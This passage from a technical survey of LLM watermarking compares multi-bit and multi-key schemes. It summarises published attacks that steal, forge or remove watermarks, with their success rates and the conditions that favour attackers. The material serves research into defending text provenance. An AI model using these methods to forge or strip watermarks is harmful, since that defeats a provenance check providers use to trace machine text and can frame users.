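In a separate comparison, MPAC also performed worse than a newer scheme, *XMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). XMark keeps MPAC's positions but favors every color except the one that matches the digit, so the detector looks for the color with the fewest tokens. To get more evidence from each token, it splits the vocabulary twice, with different keys, and favors only the tokens that are green in both splits. This makes about 56% of the vocabulary green, compared with 25% in MPAC, so it distorts the text less.

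For 64-bit messages in 1,000 tokens, XMark recovered 93.0% of the bits correctly at a perplexity of 4.50, and MPAC recovered 85.8% at 4.71. Xu and colleagues report bit accuracy rather than the share of messages recovered without error. If bit errors were independent, only about 1% of 64-bit messages would be recovered without error at 93% bit accuracy.

### Limits on message length and editing

There is also a limit on how much any scheme can embed without changing the model's probabilities on average. Gilani and colleagues calculate a capacity of about 0.28 bits per token, or 84 bits in 300 tokens, for an idealised case where the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens. Practical schemes fall far short of this. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues on texts of 250 to 350 tokens, no scheme of this kind recovered more than 0.3% of 32-bit messages.

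Messages are harder to recover from edited text. With weak watermarks and 32-bit messages, Gloaguen and colleagues found that changing 10% of the words left almost no message fully recoverable under any scheme. Stronger watermarks helped little. When the researchers replaced 20% of the words with synonyms, the best scheme recovered 6.8% of the messages. When GPT-5 mini paraphrased the texts, every scheme recovered close to 50% of the bits correctly, which is no better than guessing.

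## Drawing from a pool of keys: effects on stealing, forgery and removal

Drawing each response's key at random from a pool embeds no message, but it makes the watermark harder to steal and forge. It also makes one kind of removal easier. A watermark with a single key is cheap to steal. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, spent less than $50 on queries and could then forge or remove leading green-red watermarks with an average success rate of over 80%.

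### Why a pool dilutes the pattern

A thief who combines responses made with different keys sees only the average of the keys' preferences. A simple model gives the size of the effect. A token gets a bias of δ under the keys that make it green and no bias under the others. If the lists are independent, the average bias over n keys varies from token to token with a standard deviation of

δ√(γ(1−γ)/n)

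For δ = 2 and γ = 0.25, this spread is 0.87 with one key and 0.33 with seven. Only the spread matters, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula is a simplification, since the thief sees words, which reflect averaged probabilities rather than averaged scores. Still, as a rule of thumb, a signal that is √n times weaker takes about n times as much text to measure.

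A thief who collects more text still learns only the average of the keys' green lists, not the list of any one key. With seven keys and γ = 0.25, only about 7% of words in a given context are green under four or more keys. A forger who favors the words with the highest average therefore raises the score a little under every key, rather than a lot under one.

A small pool of keys does not hide the presence of a watermark. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) could still tell that a model was watermarked when it used three keys.

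The same cancelling helps anyone who wants to remove the mark, because the average output moves closer to the unmarked model's as the biases average out. *Linear Ensembles Wash Away Watermarks* (2026) reports that combining differently watermarked models similarly weakened their marks unless the marks were coordinated across models.

### Less forgery, more removal

Pang, Hu and colleagues were the first to measure this trade-off, in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024). They watermarked LLaMA-2-7B with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and generated up to 200 tokens for each of 500 prompts. Their detector tried every key and used the highest score, with a threshold that kept false positives below one in 1,000.

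The forger had 2.2 million tokens of watermarked text and knew the unmarked model's probabilities. The attacker trying to remove the mark could query the watermarked model many times, in proportion to the text's length.

| Keys in the pool | Successful forgeries | Successful removals |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13% | 36.2% |
| More than 7 | close to 0% | over 97% |

With a single key, 91% of forgeries succeeded. More keys also improved the quality of text after removal, because the attacker could estimate the unmarked model's choices more accurately. Pang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who had seen the model's choice under 13 keys would identify the unmarked model's first choice 71% of the time. The calculation assumes that the model always picks the highest-scoring token and that three other tokens could overtake the first choice.

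They found similar patterns with OPT-1.3B and with a context width of 4. Three keys gave the best compromise, but neither success rate was negligible, so they advise providers to limit each user's queries to the model. With three keys, forgery succeeded much less often when the attacker had collected fewer tokens. A limit should hinder removal even more directly. If removal took seven queries per token, a 200-token text would require 1,400 queries. They also recommend watching for unusual activity and verifying users' identities to stop attackers from getting around the limit by opening more accounts.

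The removal figures overstate what a provider loses by adding keys, because paraphrasing with a second language model can already remove many watermarks with far fewer queries. The pool-based attack is attractive because the text keeps the quality of the provider's own model.

### Accepting a text only if exactly one key matches

The detector in these experiments accepted a text if any key matched. *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, July 2025, since revised) proposes a stricter rule. The provider still draws one key per response, so the detector accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches. It treats a text with no matches as unmarked and a text with two or more as suspect.

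This rule makes forgery harder because the forger has learned a diluted mixture of all the keys. A weak forgery matches no key, and a strong one is likely to match several.

Suppose a forgery has the same chance p of matching each of r keys, and the matches are independent. The chance that one particular key matches and the others do not is p(1−p)^(r−1). Any of the r keys could be the one that matches, so the chance of success is

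r·p(1−p)^(r−1) ≤ (1−1/r)^(r−1)

The left side is largest when p = 1/r, which gives the limit on the right. The limit is 0.50 for two keys and 0.42 for four, and never falls below 0.37, however many keys the provider adds. As long as the assumptions hold, the limit does not depend on how much text the thief has collected.

*Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) notes that this guarantee is modest. The guarantee rules out near-certain success for an attacker, but its limit on the success rate does not shrink in proportion to the number of keys, and it does not prove that a pool beats a single key against every attack. Keeping secret which key produced which response is also not enough for a provider to satisfy the guarantee's assumptions.

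The independence assumption is essential. A thief might isolate the responses made with one of four keys without knowing which key it is. The resulting forgery has the same one-in-four chance of matching each key, but it is certain to match exactly one of them, so it always succeeds.

### How much the stricter rule helps

Aremu and colleagues compared the two rules using Llama-13B as the provider's model, with γ = 0.25 and δ = 4. They used SelfHash, a green-red variant that hashes the candidate token along with the three before it. The forger had 10,000 watermarked responses of up to 800 tokens each and knew the scheme and its settings, but not the keys. A forgery counted as a success only if the detector accepted it and language models judged the text harmful. The table gives the success rates on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and RealHarmfulQ.

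| Keys | AdvBench, any key | AdvBench, exactly one | RealHarmfulQ, any key | RealHarmfulQ, exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 68% | 50% | 65% | 47% |
| 3 | 61% | 35% | 58% | 32% |
| 4 | 51% | 21% | 45% | 18% |
| 6 | 39% | 14% | 37% | 14% |
| 8 | 35% | 12% | 22% | 6% |

With four keys, the stricter rule cut successful forgeries by more than half. Each set has only about 100 requests, so small differences, such as 14% versus 12%, may be due to chance.

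The keys also appear not to have matched independently. If they had, a success rate of 51% under the any-key rule would imply a rate of 32% to 38% under the exactly-one rule, depending on how many of the forgeries were harmful. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The measured rate was 21%, because forgeries that matched one key tended to match others too, which in this case helped the provider.

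Forgeries that match several keys are also useful to the provider as a warning. On AdvBench with four keys, the gap between 51% and 21% suggests that about 30% of attempts produced harmful text that matched two or more keys. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of matching several keys, a forger who published ten would have a 97% chance of producing at least one such match. With a single key, a failed forgery looks like ordinary unmarked text, so the provider gets no warning.

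In a separate experiment, the attacker trained another model to imitate watermarked text from the provider's Llama-7B, using 10,000 responses per key. With four keys, forgeries for AdvBench succeeded 54% of the time under the any-key rule and 6% under the exactly-one rule.

### Why the any-key rule did worse than in the earlier tests

With three keys and the any-key rule, Pang and colleagues' forger succeeded 13% of the time, and Aremu and colleagues' forger 61% of the time on AdvBench. Several differences between the experiments favored the second forger:

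- **More text:** The second forger had up to 8 million tokens, compared with 2.2 million.
- **A stronger mark:** The bias was 4 instead of 2. By the formula above, three keys at δ = 4 and γ = 0.25 leave a spread of 1.0, which is exactly what one key leaves at δ = 2 and γ = 0.5. In this rough model, the second forger's signal with three keys was as strong as the first forger's with one.
- **A lower threshold:** Aremu and colleagues allowed an overall false positive rate of 1%, ten times the limit in the earlier tests.

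The length of the forgeries may also have mattered, because the same percentage of extra green tokens gives an 800-token text twice the z-score of a 200-token text.

The success criterion cannot explain the gap, because Pang and colleagues used the easier one, which did not require the forged text to be harmful. SelfHash's wider context should also have made stealing harder. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. But a provider cannot assume that three keys will limit forgery to 13% if its watermark is strong or attackers can collect a lot of text.

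### Attackers who can sort texts by key

A pool loses much of its value if an attacker can tell which responses share a key. Aremu and colleagues first tested an attacker who received responses labeled by key, from a pool of four, and used them to sort further responses. The success rate of forgery rose from 6% with 100 labeled responses per key to 59% with 500, and leveled off at 65%.

They then withheld the labels, so the attacker had to work out the groups from the text alone. With 5,000 responses per key, forgery succeeded up to 62% of the time against Unigram, a variant whose green list never changes, and up to 45% against SelfHash. When the attacker did not know the scheme, success fell to 1% or less against SelfHash but hardly changed against Unigram.

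The attacks without labels exceeded the theoretical four-key limit of 42% against both schemes. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the thief cannot separate the keys, but a provider has no direct way to know whether a thief can.

Aremu and colleagues also tried drawing from four green-red variants, each with its own key. With Mistral-7B as the provider's model, forgery succeeded 9% of the time on AdvBench, compared with 15% to 26% for four keys of a single variant. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* notes that the bound is not guaranteed to hold for such mixtures, because the forger's chances may differ between schemes.

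### Genuine texts that fail the test

The stricter rule can also reject genuine responses. In tests on harmless prompts with SelfHash, the detector missed none with one or two keys, 2% with three and 3% with four. Aremu and colleagues attribute these misses to the higher threshold that each key needs to keep the overall false positive rate at 1%.

Chance matches with a second key may contribute. At a threshold meant to give 1% false positives, their SelfHash detector flagged 2.0% of unmarked texts and 2.3% of texts that carried a different mark. Each test used only 300 texts, so some of the excess may be luck, but Fernandez and colleagues also found that z-scores produce too many false positives. If a genuine text matches a second key by chance, the detector rejects it under the exactly-one rule but still accepts it under the any-key rule.

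Ordinary editing creates a bigger problem. If a user combines two responses in one document, and each response's key is drawn at random from a pool of four, the keys will differ 75% of the time. With three responses, the document will contain at least two keys 94% of the time. If each part is long enough for the detector to find its key, the document looks like a forgery even though the provider's model wrote all of it. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that the detector report "multiple keys detected: requires review" instead of forgery.

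A pool also doesn't stop someone from changing the meaning of a genuine response with a few edits, because the edited text still matches the original key. Pang and colleagues found that 94% of watermarked texts stayed above z = 4 after GPT-4 changed a few words to make them inaccurate.

### The reply to the removal problem

Aremu and colleagues discuss removal mainly in terms of texts pieced together from several responses. Such a text may carry too little of each key's watermark for a test with any single key to detect it. They suggest adding a second test that combines the evidence from all keys, but do not evaluate one.

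A simplified calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose a response would score z = 6 under its own key. A text of the same length drawn equally from four keys would score about 1.5 under each. Combining the evidence from all four would give about 3, which is enough for detection at a false positive rate of 1% but not at the usual threshold of z > 4. With n keys, the combined score is proportional to 1/√n.

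They also report that a pool leaves resistance to paraphrasing unchanged. After Dipper rewrote SelfHash texts, between 1% and 3% escaped detection, with no clear trend from one key to four. When the paraphraser also used stolen information about the watermark, 90% escaped with one key and 88% with four. The pool therefore gave almost no protection against this kind of removal, even though it made forgery much harder. Neither test included the removal attack that Pang and colleagues had measured, which exploits the pool, and that problem remains open.

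### A fixed key for each user

A fixed key for each user does not provide this dilution, because all the text an account receives is watermarked with the same key. The single-key success rates therefore apply. These were 91% in Pang and colleagues' experiment and 73% to 75% in Aremu and colleagues' experiment with Llama-13B.

To frame another user, a thief would need that user's watermarked text. Few people publish anything close to 2.2 million tokens (roughly 1.6 million words), though an organization that publishes automatically generated text might.

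Giving each account a fixed key may also make the watermark somewhat easier to remove, as drawing from a pool does. Someone with seven accounts has seven keys and can average over them much as an attacker averages over a pool. This is an inference from Pang and colleagues' results, and they did not test it, but it gives providers another reason to check who is opening accounts.

Schemes such as MPAC instead use one key for everyone and embed a user identifier. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) found in *Pin It on Anyone* that an attacker can redirect such an identifier to another user.

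If a provider combines tracing with dilution by giving each of 1,000 users a pool of four keys, the detector has to run 4,000 tests per text instead of 1,000. To keep the overall false positive rate at 10⁻⁶, each test needs a threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 10⁻⁹ for one key per user. In a 200-token text with γ = 0.25, the stricter threshold requires only one or two more green tokens. Each user gains the protection of four keys, but also the greater exposure to removal.
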